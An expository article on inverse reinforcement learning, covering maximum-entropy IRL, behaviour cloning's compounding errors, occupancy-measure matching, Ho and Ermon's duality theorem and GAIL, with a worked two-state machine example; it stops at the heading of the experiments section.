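# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and occupancy matching: learning rewards from expert trajectories

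## Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a rule that scores situations and actions, from recorded expert behaviour, assuming that the expert was trying to score well under it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the inverse problem to machine learning in 2000, though control theorists had worked on a version of it since the 1960s under the name inverse optimal control. Some IRL methods choose the reward that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. Others train a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's and turn its output into a reward. Both kinds draw heavily on maximum-entropy IRL, a method from 2008.

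### States, actions and rewards

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$. These probabilities are the transition dynamics, and they depend only on the current state and action. The agent also earns a reward $r(s,a)$. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$; a trajectory that the expert produced is an expert trajectory, or demonstration. The return of a trajectory is its discounted total reward,

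$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t),$$

where the discount $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of the same reward now. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

In IRL everything in this description is available except $r$. In its place there is a set of demonstrations.

A machine with two states, Working and Stopped, illustrates the terms. Working has two actions, "continue", which keeps the machine in Working, and "slip", which leads to Stopped. Stopped has a single action, which leads back to Working. The discount is 0.9, and the expert slips 10% of the time.

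| State | Action | Next state | True reward | Expert's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | continue | Working | 1 | 0.9 |
| Working | slip | Stopped | 1 | 0.1 |
| Stopped | only action | Working | 0 | 1 |

The demonstrations contain only states and actions. The reward column lets readers compare an inferred reward with the true one.

### Why infer a reward at all

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the classic argument for learning a reward from an expert's demonstrations, even though copying the expert's actions looks simpler. In their example, a competent highway driver trades off speed, following distance, lane position and much else, and could not write the weights down, but can easily show someone how to drive. Abbeel and Ng point out that reinforcement learning as a field presupposes that the reward is "the most succinct,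 robust, and transferable definition of the task". If so, the reward is the thing to learn from the demonstration.

The strongest argument for learning a reward is that it transfers to new situations. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after watching an expert's routes. A robot that copies the expert learns to turn right at a particular junction, but not what to do at a junction the expert never reached. A robot that has learned to prefer fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route anywhere. A learned reward also helps when the robot's body differs from the expert's, since the expert's best action may then be the wrong one for the robot. Economists estimate preferences for much the same reason. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe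 a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been very high and have varied little. Because past behaviour alone could not show what a tax cut would do, the researchers estimated consumers' preferences under the old tax and used them to compute how people would behave under new ones. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps, where a route preference function with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, improved route quality by 16–24%.

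A reward learned in one environment may not transfer to another, because many different rewards fit the same behaviour and can favour different behaviour once the environment changes. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) build on the finding that a reward transfers to new dynamics when the demonstrations come from environments with sufficiently different dynamics. Such demonstrations are hard to collect, so their method chooses which environments to request more of them in.

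People can also inspect a reward. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) fitted a model to the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They could express the result as a number of seconds for each mile of a given road type and each kind of turn, plus 1.4 seconds for every extra road segment. They could do this because the reward was a weighted sum of 22 hand-made features, but nobody can read a reward with 360 million parameters this way.

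A learner with the right reward may do better than the expert it learned from. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, tested this in a helicopter simulator. They made five flawed demonstrations of hovering, each 100 steps long, by adding noise to the choices of an optimal controller. From these they inferred a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) and computed the best controller for it. Scored on the true cost, the new controller was always at least as good as the demonstrations and often better. The setup favoured the method because the errors were random scatter around optimal behaviour and the true cost had the same quadratic form as the model's.

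### Behaviour cloning and compounding errors

Behaviour cloning is the direct alternative. It treats the demonstrations as a labelled dataset, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels, and fits a policy by supervised learning. In the form that Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give, the cloned policy is

$$\pi_{\text{BC}} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{expert}} \left[\log \pi(a\mid s)\right].$$

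This needs no reward, no model of the dynamics and no practice in the environment, which explains its popularity.

The weakness is that supervised learning assumes test inputs resemble training inputs, but the policy's own actions determine its later inputs. One wrong action can carry the learner into a state that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to err again. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability of a wrong action in the states the expert visits, and let each of $T$ steps cost at most 1. The clone's total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$, compared with $T\epsilon$ if errors were independent.

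*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for why an imitator's loss can grow with the square of the run's length $T$. If the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, its first error falls on step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and a learner that never recovers loses all $T-t+1$ remaining steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps in a run of 100 and about 18.8 in a run of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

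Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). It runs the learner, has the expert label each state the learner reached with the right action, adds those labels to the data and retrains. The excess cost then grows as $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When an expert can quickly recover from a mistake, $u$ is small and the growth is linear in $T$. DAgger requires the expert to be available throughout training.

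The quadratic bound can be improved in some settings. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss shown above. It proves that if the expert never randomises and the policy uses the same parameters at every time step, the error grows only linearly with the length of the task, and does not grow at all if the total reward stays within a fixed range. In the paper's experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap to the expert. Quadratic growth returns when the policy can differ between time steps, and it can also return when the expert acts randomly.

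Continuous actions, such as motor torques, are harder to imitate. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for a broad class of cloning algorithms, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and that longer demonstrations do not help. Because a better loss function will not remove the problem, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes changing how the learner acts and how people gather the data.

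So compounding errors are a good argument for IRL in some settings and a weak one in others. Where they are a serious problem, a learned reward helps because the learner can practise in the states its own mistakes lead to, using the reward to score its actions there.

### The entropy bonus and the soft-optimal policy

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a model of how rewards produce behaviour. A model in which the expert always takes the best action fails on real data because it gives probability zero to any action that is strictly worse than another. A single mistake in the demonstrations therefore rules out every reward that ranks the two actions correctly.

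The usual repair is to suppose that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The measure of randomness is the entropy of the action choice, written $H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))$. It is the average of $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over the actions that the policy picks in state $s$, which is zero for a certain choice and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for a coin flip. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\right].$$

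The weight $\alpha$ is the temperature. The policy that maximises this objective is the soft-optimal policy, and three equations define it:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

$$V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big), \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\alpha}\right).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and behaving soft-optimally afterwards, and $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$. These equations differ from ordinary dynamic programming only in replacing the hard maximum over actions with a smooth maximum, the log of a sum of exponentials.

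Under this policy, an action's probability grows exponentially with its $Q$ value. If two actions' $Q$ values differ by 2, the policy picks the better one about 7.4 times as often as the other at temperature 1, about 55 times as often at temperature 0.5, and only about 1.6 times as often at temperature 4. The policy approaches the ordinary optimal policy as the temperature falls to zero, and a uniform one as the temperature rises without limit. Doubling both the reward and the temperature leaves the policy unchanged, so behaviour alone cannot determine the scale of either, and IRL methods commonly fix the temperature at 1. The last equation then becomes $\log \pi(a\mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. This quantity, the soft advantage, measures how good an action is relative to the value of its state. It is never positive, because a probability never exceeds 1.

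The entropy bonus is odd as a psychological claim, and Rawat and Rust say they see no clear reason why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. Economists derive the same formula differently. They assume that people choose optimally but respond to passing influences that the observer cannot see. If those influences follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the choices look exactly soft-optimal to the observer. Under either interpretation, the model makes mistakes random, and rarer the more reward they lose. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) consider this useful in practice because the model gives every set of demonstrations some probability, even when no interesting reward would make all of them optimal.

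### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Abbeel and Ng had already found a way to match an expert's performance without knowing the expert's reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s) = \theta\cdot\phi(s)$. For a driver, the features might record whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit something. A policy's expected return is then the dot product of $\theta$ and its expected discounted feature counts. If the learner's counts equal the expert's, the two have the same expected return for any $\theta$.

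The trouble is that many policies have the same counts, and many weights, including all zeros, make any behaviour optimal. Ziebart and colleagues settled the first ambiguity in 2008 with the principle of maximum entropy: among all distributions over trajectories that match the expert's feature counts, take the most random one, because any other would add a preference that the data do not support. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

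$$P(\zeta\mid\theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $f_\zeta$ is the total of the features along trajectory $\zeta$, so that $\theta\cdot f_\zeta$ is the trajectory's reward, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by $e \approx 2.7$.

This is another way to describe the soft-optimal policy. At temperature 1, with certain outcomes and no discounting, the log-probability of each action is $r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$. When these log-probabilities are summed along a trajectory, the state values cancel in pairs, leaving the total reward minus the starting state's value, which is $\log Z$.

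An example from the 2008 paper shows why it matters to count whole trajectories. Three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. A model that scores each turn by its best continuation alone splits its probability evenly at the first fork, so the separate route gets 50% and the two that share a road get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third, because its smooth maximum adds $\log 2$ to the value of the shared road, which has two good continuations.

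To fit the weights, one maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. The gradient of the average log-likelihood has a simple form:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \underbrace{\tilde f}_{\text{expert's feature counts}} - \underbrace{\sum_\zeta P(\zeta\mid\theta)\, f_\zeta}_{\text{model's feature counts}}$$

Suppose taxi drivers cover 40% of their distance on motorways and the current model predicts 25%. The gradient then raises the weight on motorways until the two figures agree. At that point the learner matches the expert's counts, which was Abbeel and Ng's condition for equal performance.

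The taxi data covered more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 drivers over 12 weeks. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the driver's route by distance. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%, and the model that weighs each turn separately gave 77.3%. The advantage over the turn-by-turn model is statistically significant but small.

The 2008 method handles random outcomes by multiplying the formula above by the transition probabilities, and Gleave and Toyer explain why the resulting policy takes too many risks. Suppose a shortcut sometimes reaches the goal and sometimes ends in disaster. The successful trajectory has a high reward, so the model makes it likely, as though the agent could choose the outcome. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) replaced the entropy of whole trajectories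 with causal entropy, which sums the randomness of each action given only what the agent knew at that moment. Maximising causal entropy while matching the expert's counts yields exactly the soft-optimal policy, with $\theta$ as the reward weights. The gradient keeps the same form, and it extends to a reward computed by a neural network if the derivative of the reward replaces the features, although the feature-matching justification no longer applies.

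The second term of the gradient limited the method because it took so much computation. Finding the model's feature counts requires solving for the soft-optimal policy under the current weights, working backwards through the values of all states, and then running that policy forwards to see how often it visits each state. The whole computation must be repeated after every change to the weights, however small. Rawat and Rust estimate that a single backward sweep takes about $|A||S|^2$ operations for $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ states, and each sweep only multiplies the remaining error by the discount factor $\gamma$. Cutting the error a hundredfold takes about 44 sweeps when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and about 460 when it is 0.99.

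The Pittsburgh road network had over 300,000 states, but each road segment leads to only a few others, so a sweep takes far fewer operations than the general formula gives. Even so, Ziebart and colleagues saved time by considering only a limited set of reasonably good routes. A robot arm has no such structure. Six joint angles with ten settings each make a million states, so one sweep takes around $10^{12}$ operations per action. The computation also requires the transition probabilities, which are not available for a physical robot.

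## Occupancy measures, and why inverse reinforcement learning matches them

Maximum-entropy IRL stops adjusting its reward once the learner's feature counts equal the expert's, but those counts cover only the chosen features. The occupancy measure gives the discounted frequency with which a policy visits every state-action pair. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that running IRL with an unrestricted reward, then running reinforcement learning on the recovered reward, produces the policy that minimises a distance between its occupancy measure and the expert's, minus an entropy term. When only the policy is needed, a learner can therefore minimise this objective directly and skip the computationally intensive search for a reward.

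### The occupancy measure and its constraints

The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\big[q_0(s,a)+\gamma\,q_1(s,a)+\gamma^2 q_2(s,a)+\cdots\big],$$

where $q_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$.

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies sum to 1. If we run the policy and stop after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, $\rho_\pi$ is the distribution of the last state-action pair. Ho and Ermon leave the factor out, which only rescales the measure, so theirs sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 at a discount of 0.9.

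Not every set of frequencies is possible. A policy can be in a state only if it started there or arrived from somewhere, so for every state $s$,

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} T(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a'),$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states. These are the Bellman flow constraints. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, suggest reading them as a conservation law: some probability enters at the start, and the dynamics carry the rest forward.

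If the two-state machine starts in Working, the frequency of Stopped must equal 0.9 times the frequency of slips. The expert slips on a tenth of its visits to Working, so Stopped has 0.09 times the frequency of Working. The two frequencies must sum to 1, so Working has frequency $1/1.09 \approx 0.917$. The table adds a learner that slips twice as often.

| State-action pair | Expert (slips 10%) | Learner (slips 20%) |
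|---|---|---|
| Working, continue | 0.826 | 0.678 |
| Working, slip | 0.092 | 0.169 |
| Stopped, return | 0.083 | 0.153 |

We can recover the policy from these numbers. Dividing the expert's 0.092 by the total of 0.917 for Working gives 0.1, the probability of a slip. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) give a short proof that any non-negative numbers satisfying the flow constraints are the occupancy measure of exactly one policy, $\pi(a\mid s)=\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$. The formula is undefined for states with zero frequency, where the policy can choose any action without changing the measure.

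Because the constraints are linear, any weighted average of two valid occupancy measures is also valid. The possible measures therefore form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. For this machine, the whole set is one line segment. Suppose a fair coin toss at the start of each run decides whether the machine will never slip or always slip. Never slipping puts all the frequency on "continue", while always slipping puts 0.526 on "slip" and 0.474 on Stopped. The average is 0.5 on "continue", 0.263 on "slip" and 0.237 on Stopped. A single policy that slips on 34% of its visits to Working has the same measure. The figure is below 50% because a machine that always slips spends less time in Working.

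### Return is linear in occupancy

The expected return follows from the occupancy measure by a weighted sum:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

The left side is the normalised return, which is the discounted average reward per step. The reward is 1 in Working and 0 in Stopped, so the expert's normalised return is 0.917. A policy that never made a mistake could reach 1.

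The machine's normalised return is a nonlinear function of the slip probability $p$, namely $1/(1+0.9p)$, but it is linear in the occupancy measure. Ordinary reinforcement learning is therefore a linear program, meaning that it maximises a linear function under linear constraints. Ho and Ermon's proof will rely mostly on this linearity.

Linearity also explains why an imitator should match the expert's occupancy measure. If two policies have nearly the same occupancy measure, they have nearly the same return under every bounded reward, including the unknown one that the expert was following. *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models* (2021) uses a bound of this kind to justify distribution matching. In the table, the learner has moved 0.148 of the total frequency from "continue" to the other two pairs, so the normalised returns can differ by at most 0.148 for any reward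 between 0 and 1. Under the true reward, they differ by 0.070.

### Actions, states, pairs or whole trajectories

A learner could try to match the expert in several ways, and the weaker ones leave room for different behaviour.

Behaviour cloning matches the actions given the states. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, write its objective as an average, over the expert's states, of the divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. With a perfect fit, this gives the expert's policy, as occupancy matching does. The two objectives differ when the fit is imperfect, because cloning ignores which states an error leads to. Suppose the machine took ten steps on average to leave Stopped. A learner that slipped 20% of the time would lose 0.165 of its time in Working relative to the expert, up from 0.070, but its cloning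 loss on each recorded choice in Working would not change.

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested how much this matters by building a variant that keeps cloning's measure of divergence but applies it to state-action pairs. They compared methods on simulated robots and concluded that matching the expert's states accounts for most of the advantage of IRL methods over cloning.

*Learning from Observation* (2025) points out that matching states alone is not always enough. In a ring of rooms where each run starts in a random room, an expert that always walks clockwise and a learner that always walks anticlockwise visit every room equally often. Matching pairs of successive states distinguishes the two without using the expert's actions, so it suits demonstrations that consist only of observations. Matching states is enough for the two-state machine, because the time it spends in Working determines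 how often it slips.

Matching state-action pairs determines the policy in every state the expert visits, if the expert's choices depend only on the current state. It does not preserve order or correlation over time. For example, the machine governed by a coin toss slips either at every step of a run or at none, yet it has the same occupancy measure as the machine that slips 34% of the time.

Only matching the distribution of whole trajectories would detect that difference. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) argues that the real goal of imitation is to match trajectories, but that estimating their distribution takes too many samples because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with length. It therefore matches state-action pairs instead. The divergence between pairs is a lower bound on the divergence between trajectories, so a small mismatch in occupancy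 does not guarantee similar trajectories. This does not affect the expected return, because the two machines have the same expected return under any reward that depends only on the current state and action.

### Ho and Ermon's duality theorem

Ho and Ermon consider IRL over all possible reward functions. So much freedom invites overfitting, so they add a regulariser $\psi(r)$, a convex function that penalises some rewards more than others. With the sign changed from their costs to rewards, IRL chooses

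$$\tilde r=\arg\max_r\;\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\,r(s,a)-\max_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)+\bar H(\pi)\Big]-\psi(r).$$

The first term is the expert's return. The bracket is the most that any policy can earn under the same reward, with the entropy bonus included; $\bar H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy's choices, averaged over the states it visits. IRL thus looks for a reward under which the expert does as well as possible relative to the best alternative. Reinforcement learning on $\tilde r$ then produces a soft-optimal policy $\tilde\pi$. The theorem replaces both steps with one:

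$$\tilde\pi=\arg\min_\pi\;\psi^*(\rho_E-\rho_\pi)-\bar H(\pi).$$

The function $\psi^*$ is the convex conjugate of $\psi$:

$$\psi^*(x)=\max_r\;\Big[\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)-\psi(r)\Big].$$

The function $\psi$ assigns a penalty $\psi(r)$ to each reward $r$. Given a gap $x$ between the expert's frequencies and the learner's, each reward yields a difference in return. The conjugate is the largest value, over all rewards, of that difference minus the penalty. When the penalties are small, even a tiny gap produces a large value, which shrinks as the penalties grow.

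The proof treats the two steps as opposite sides of one function,

$$L(\rho,r)=\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_E(s,a)-\rho(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a)-\bar H(\rho)-\psi(r).$$

IRL maximizes $L$ over $r$, and reinforcement learning minimizes it over $\rho$. Since policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one, searching over policies is the same as searching over the convex set of valid measures. For a fixed reward, $L$ is convex in $\rho$ because the return is linear and the entropy is strictly concave. For a fixed $\rho$, $L$ is concave in $r$. Under these conditions a standard minimax theorem applies, so the order of minimization and maximization does not matter. There is a saddle point, a pair $(\rho,r)$ where changing $\rho$ alone cannot lower $L$ and changing $r$ alone cannot raise it.

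IRL followed by reinforcement learning finds the saddle point by fixing the reward first. We can instead start with the policy and, for each candidate, find the reward that maximises $L$. By definition, that maximum is $\psi^*(\rho_E-\rho_\pi)-\bar H(\pi)$, which we then minimise over policies. This objective is strictly convex in the occupancy measure, so it has a single minimiser, and both orders reach the same occupancy measure and hence the same policy. The argument needs occupancy measures because the return is not linear in the policy's probabilities, so convexity would be lost if we worked with policies directly.

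The quadratic penalty $\psi(r)=\sum r(s,a)^2/2k$, which weakens as $k$ grows, illustrates the theorem. Its conjugate is $k/2$ times the squared distance between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures. On the machine, minimising the conjugate minus the entropy term gives a learner that slips 27% of the time at $k=1$, 14% at $k=10$ and 10.5% at $k=100$. The entropy term makes the learner behave more randomly than the expert, and a larger $k$ reduces this effect by giving more weight to matching the expert's occupancy measure.

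### Without a regulariser, the match is exact

If $\psi$ is constant, it penalizes no reward more than any other. A large enough reward can then turn any gap between the learner's and expert's occupancy measures into an arbitrarily large difference in return, so the conjugate is infinite unless the gap is zero. The learner's occupancy measure must therefore equal the expert's exactly, including the expert's slips, which is Ho and Ermon's corollary. The problem is now to find the valid occupancy measure $\rho$ with the highest entropy $\bar H(\rho)$, subject to $\rho = \rho_E$ for every state-action pair.

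This formulation helps explain what the reward is, even though the constraints leave only one candidate. Constrained problems of this kind have a multiplier for each constraint. With the right multipliers, we can replace the constraints with terms in the objective, each weighted by its multiplier, without changing the solution. The rewards that IRL finds are these multipliers (Ho and Ermon's costs are the same numbers with the sign reversed).

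We can compute them for the machine. With no reward, a learner that maximises entropy would slip 39% of the time. The rate is below 50% because slipping leads to Stopped, where the learner has no choice to make and so gains no entropy. At the expert's slip rate of 10%, each extra unit of slip frequency would still add about 2.10 units of entropy. A reward of $-2.10$ for each slip, and zero for everything else, cancels that gain, so the soft-optimal policy slips 10% of the time.

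A penalty of 2.34 for every step in Stopped, with no penalty for slips, would work equally well. Neither penalty is the machine's true reward. Kang (2026) notes in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that occupancy matching constrains where the policy goes, and that recovering a reward requires further assumptions.

The multiplier view also explains why maximum-entropy IRL repeatedly corrects the reward. This is a form of dual ascent, an optimisation method that alternates between solving the problem with the multipliers fixed and adjusting the multipliers. Dual ascent works well when the fixed-multiplier problem takes little computation to solve, but in IRL it takes a lot.

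### Feature matching as a restricted class of rewards

A regulariser can also restrict rewards to a class by being zero for rewards in the class and infinite for all others. The conjugate is then the largest difference in return between expert and learner under any reward in the class. Older methods of learning from an expert correspond to particular choices of class.

Abbeel and Ng used rewards that are weighted sums of features, and Ho and Ermon describe the weights $\theta$ as having length at most 1. The largest difference in return between the learner and the expert is then the Euclidean distance between their vectors of expected feature counts. If that distance is at most $\epsilon$, the learner's return is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, whichever reward in the class is the true one.

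Their algorithm reaches this point by keeping a list of policies. Each round, it finds the weights for which the expert's return exceeds that of every listed policy by the widest margin, computes the optimal policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. When no weights give a margin above $\epsilon$, some random mixture of the listed policies matches the expert's feature counts to within $\epsilon$. The mixture picks one policy at the start of each run, like the coin toss above. Syed and colleagues later averaged occupancy measures in the same way to turn any such mixture into a single policy with the same return.

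The weights the algorithm finds as it runs need not resemble the true reward, as Abbeel and Ng note. Their guarantee is about performance, and the number of demonstrations it assumes depends on the number of features, not the number of states. For 64 features, a normalised error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations. That many are enough in the worst case, but the formula does not show that they are necessary.

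Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, objected that under this guarantee a learner that matches a poor expert will be nearly as poor. They restricted the class further, to weights that are non-negative and sum to 1, which assumes that the designer knows which features are good, though not how good. The largest difference in return is then the learner's shortfall on the feature where it trails the expert most. This shortfall is negative when the learner beats the expert on every feature, so minimising it can produce a learner that is better than the expert.

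Suppose the machine's only feature is whether it is in the Working state. Abbeel and Ng's method matches the expert's count of 0.917, so its learner slips 10% of the time. Syed and Schapire's method raises the count to its maximum of 1, so its learner never slips. The improvement of 0.083 comes entirely from the designer's assumption that Working is good. If that assumption were wrong, the learner would do worse than the expert.

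Both classes are limited by their small size. If no reward in the class explains the expert's behaviour, a learner can match every feature count and still behave quite differently. Abbeel and Ng show that when the features approximately describe the true reward, the loss in return stays in proportion to the error, but the loss can be severe when the features are badly chosen. In Ho and Ermon's tests on a simulated four-legged robot, methods using these two classes consistently did worse than choosing actions at random.

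Adding features brings feature matching closer to occupancy matching. Syed and colleagues note that with one feature for every state-action pair, the feature counts are the occupancy measure.

### Why exact matching fails with finite data

The corollary assumes that the learner knows the expert's occupancy measure. In practice, the learner must estimate it from the frequencies in a limited set of demonstrations. For a robot arm with a million states, a hundred demonstrations of 50 steps each cover at most 0.5% of the states. Every other state has a recorded frequency of zero, so exact matching requires the learner to avoid all of them, including states that the expert may well visit in other demonstrations.

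The same thing can happen on the machine, where 20 recorded choices from Working have a 12% chance of containing no slip. If none appears, exact matching requires a learner that never slips, and a soft-optimal policy never slips only if the penalty for slipping is infinite.

Recorded frequencies may even be impossible to match. If a recording ends just after a slip, the data contain a slip with no visit to Stopped after it. This violates the flow constraints, so no policy has that occupancy measure. Random outcomes cause the same problem more widely, because the fraction of times an action led to a given state in the data will seldom equal the true probability. Exact matching is also computationally impractical when a neural network represents the policy, because it imposes one constraint for every state-action pair.

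Ho and Ermon put a regulariser back, which penalises a mismatch without forbidding it. The choice of regulariser determines which distance is used, and the distance affects how easily the learner can improve. Zhu and colleagues warn that distances that compare probabilities one state-action pair at a time give little guidance when the learner and expert visit different states, as they often do early in training. They survey alternatives that measure how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

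For large problems, Ho and Ermon wanted a regulariser that, unlike feature matching, allows a rich class of rewards. They also wanted the learner to be able to estimate its conjugate from samples, without a separate constraint for every state-action pair. The conjugate of the regulariser they chose for GAIL measures how well the best possible classifier can tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's.

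## Rewards from a discriminator: GAIL and its variants

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a learner and a discriminator against each other. The discriminator, usually a neural network, estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that a state-action pair came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner earns more reward for pairs with a higher $D$. As the learner's behaviour changes, the discriminator is retrained on the new behaviour. Ho and Ermon took this design from generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 to generate realistic data. Most later adversarial methods keep the design but change the formula that turns $D$ into a reward.

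### From the regulariser to a classifier

GAIL's regulariser allows any reward that is positive everywhere, and penalises it according to its values on the expert's state-action pairs:

$$\psi(r)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\Big[r(s,a)-\log\big(1-e^{-r(s,a)}\big)\Big].$$

The bracket is infinite at zero reward, reaches its lowest point at $\log 2\approx 0.69$, and then grows roughly in line with the reward. The reason for this odd choice becomes clear if we write each reward as $r=-\log(1-D)$, with $D$ between 0 and 1, which is possible for any positive number. The bracket becomes $r-\log D$, and the conjugate becomes

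$$\psi^*(\rho_E-\rho_\pi)=\max_D\sum_{s,a}\Big[\rho_E(s,a)\log D(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

This is the usual objective for training a classifier. It is high when $D$ is near 1 on the expert's pairs and near 0 on the learner's. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round, so $D$ and $1-D$ change places in their formulas.)

Each pair has its own term in the sum, so we can maximise the terms one at a time. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\rho_E/D=\rho_\pi/(1-D)$, and therefore

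$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)},\qquad \log\frac{D^*(s,a)}{1-D^*(s,a)}=\log\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

The second equation is the density-ratio identity. The log-odds of the best discriminator equal the log of the ratio between the two occupancy measures. This log-ratio, $\ell$ from here on, is positive where the expert goes more often than the learner and negative where the expert goes less often. Training a classifier on samples from two distributions thus estimates their ratio even when neither distribution is known.

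Substituting $D^*$ into the objective gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, minus $\log 4$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the sum of two Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences, one from the expert's measure to the average of the two measures and one from the learner's measure to that average. The KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum P\log(P/Q)$, is zero only if $P$ and $Q$ are equal. The Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 when the measures are equal to $2\log 2\approx 1.39$ when they do not overlap.

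In the two-state machine, "continue" accounts for 0.826 of the expert's frequency and 0.678 of the frequency of the learner that slips 20% of the time, so $D^*=0.55$ there. For slips and for steps in Stopped, $D^*=0.35$. The divergence is small, at 0.030, and on an equal mix of expert and learner data, even this best possible discriminator would classify only 57% of the samples correctly.

### The training loop

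Ho and Ermon's algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator, raising $\log D$ on the expert's pairs and $\log(1-D)$ on the learner's.
3. Give each pair in the learner's trajectories the reward $-\log(1-D)$.
4. Take one step of reinforcement learning on that reward, with an optional entropy bonus of weight $\lambda$.

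The loop does not solve a full reinforcement learning problem between reward updates, which maximum-entropy IRL must do. It also needs no transition probabilities, only the ability to run the policy.

The policy steps have to be small. On the machine, the 20% learner earns 0.80 for "continue" and 0.43 for everything else. If it maximised this reward completely, it would never slip again. Only the expert's data would then contain slips, so $D$ would approach 1 for them and their reward would grow without limit. Maximising the new reward completely would produce a learner that always slips. Ho and Ermon prevented such swings with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one step.

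### Ho and Ermon's experiments

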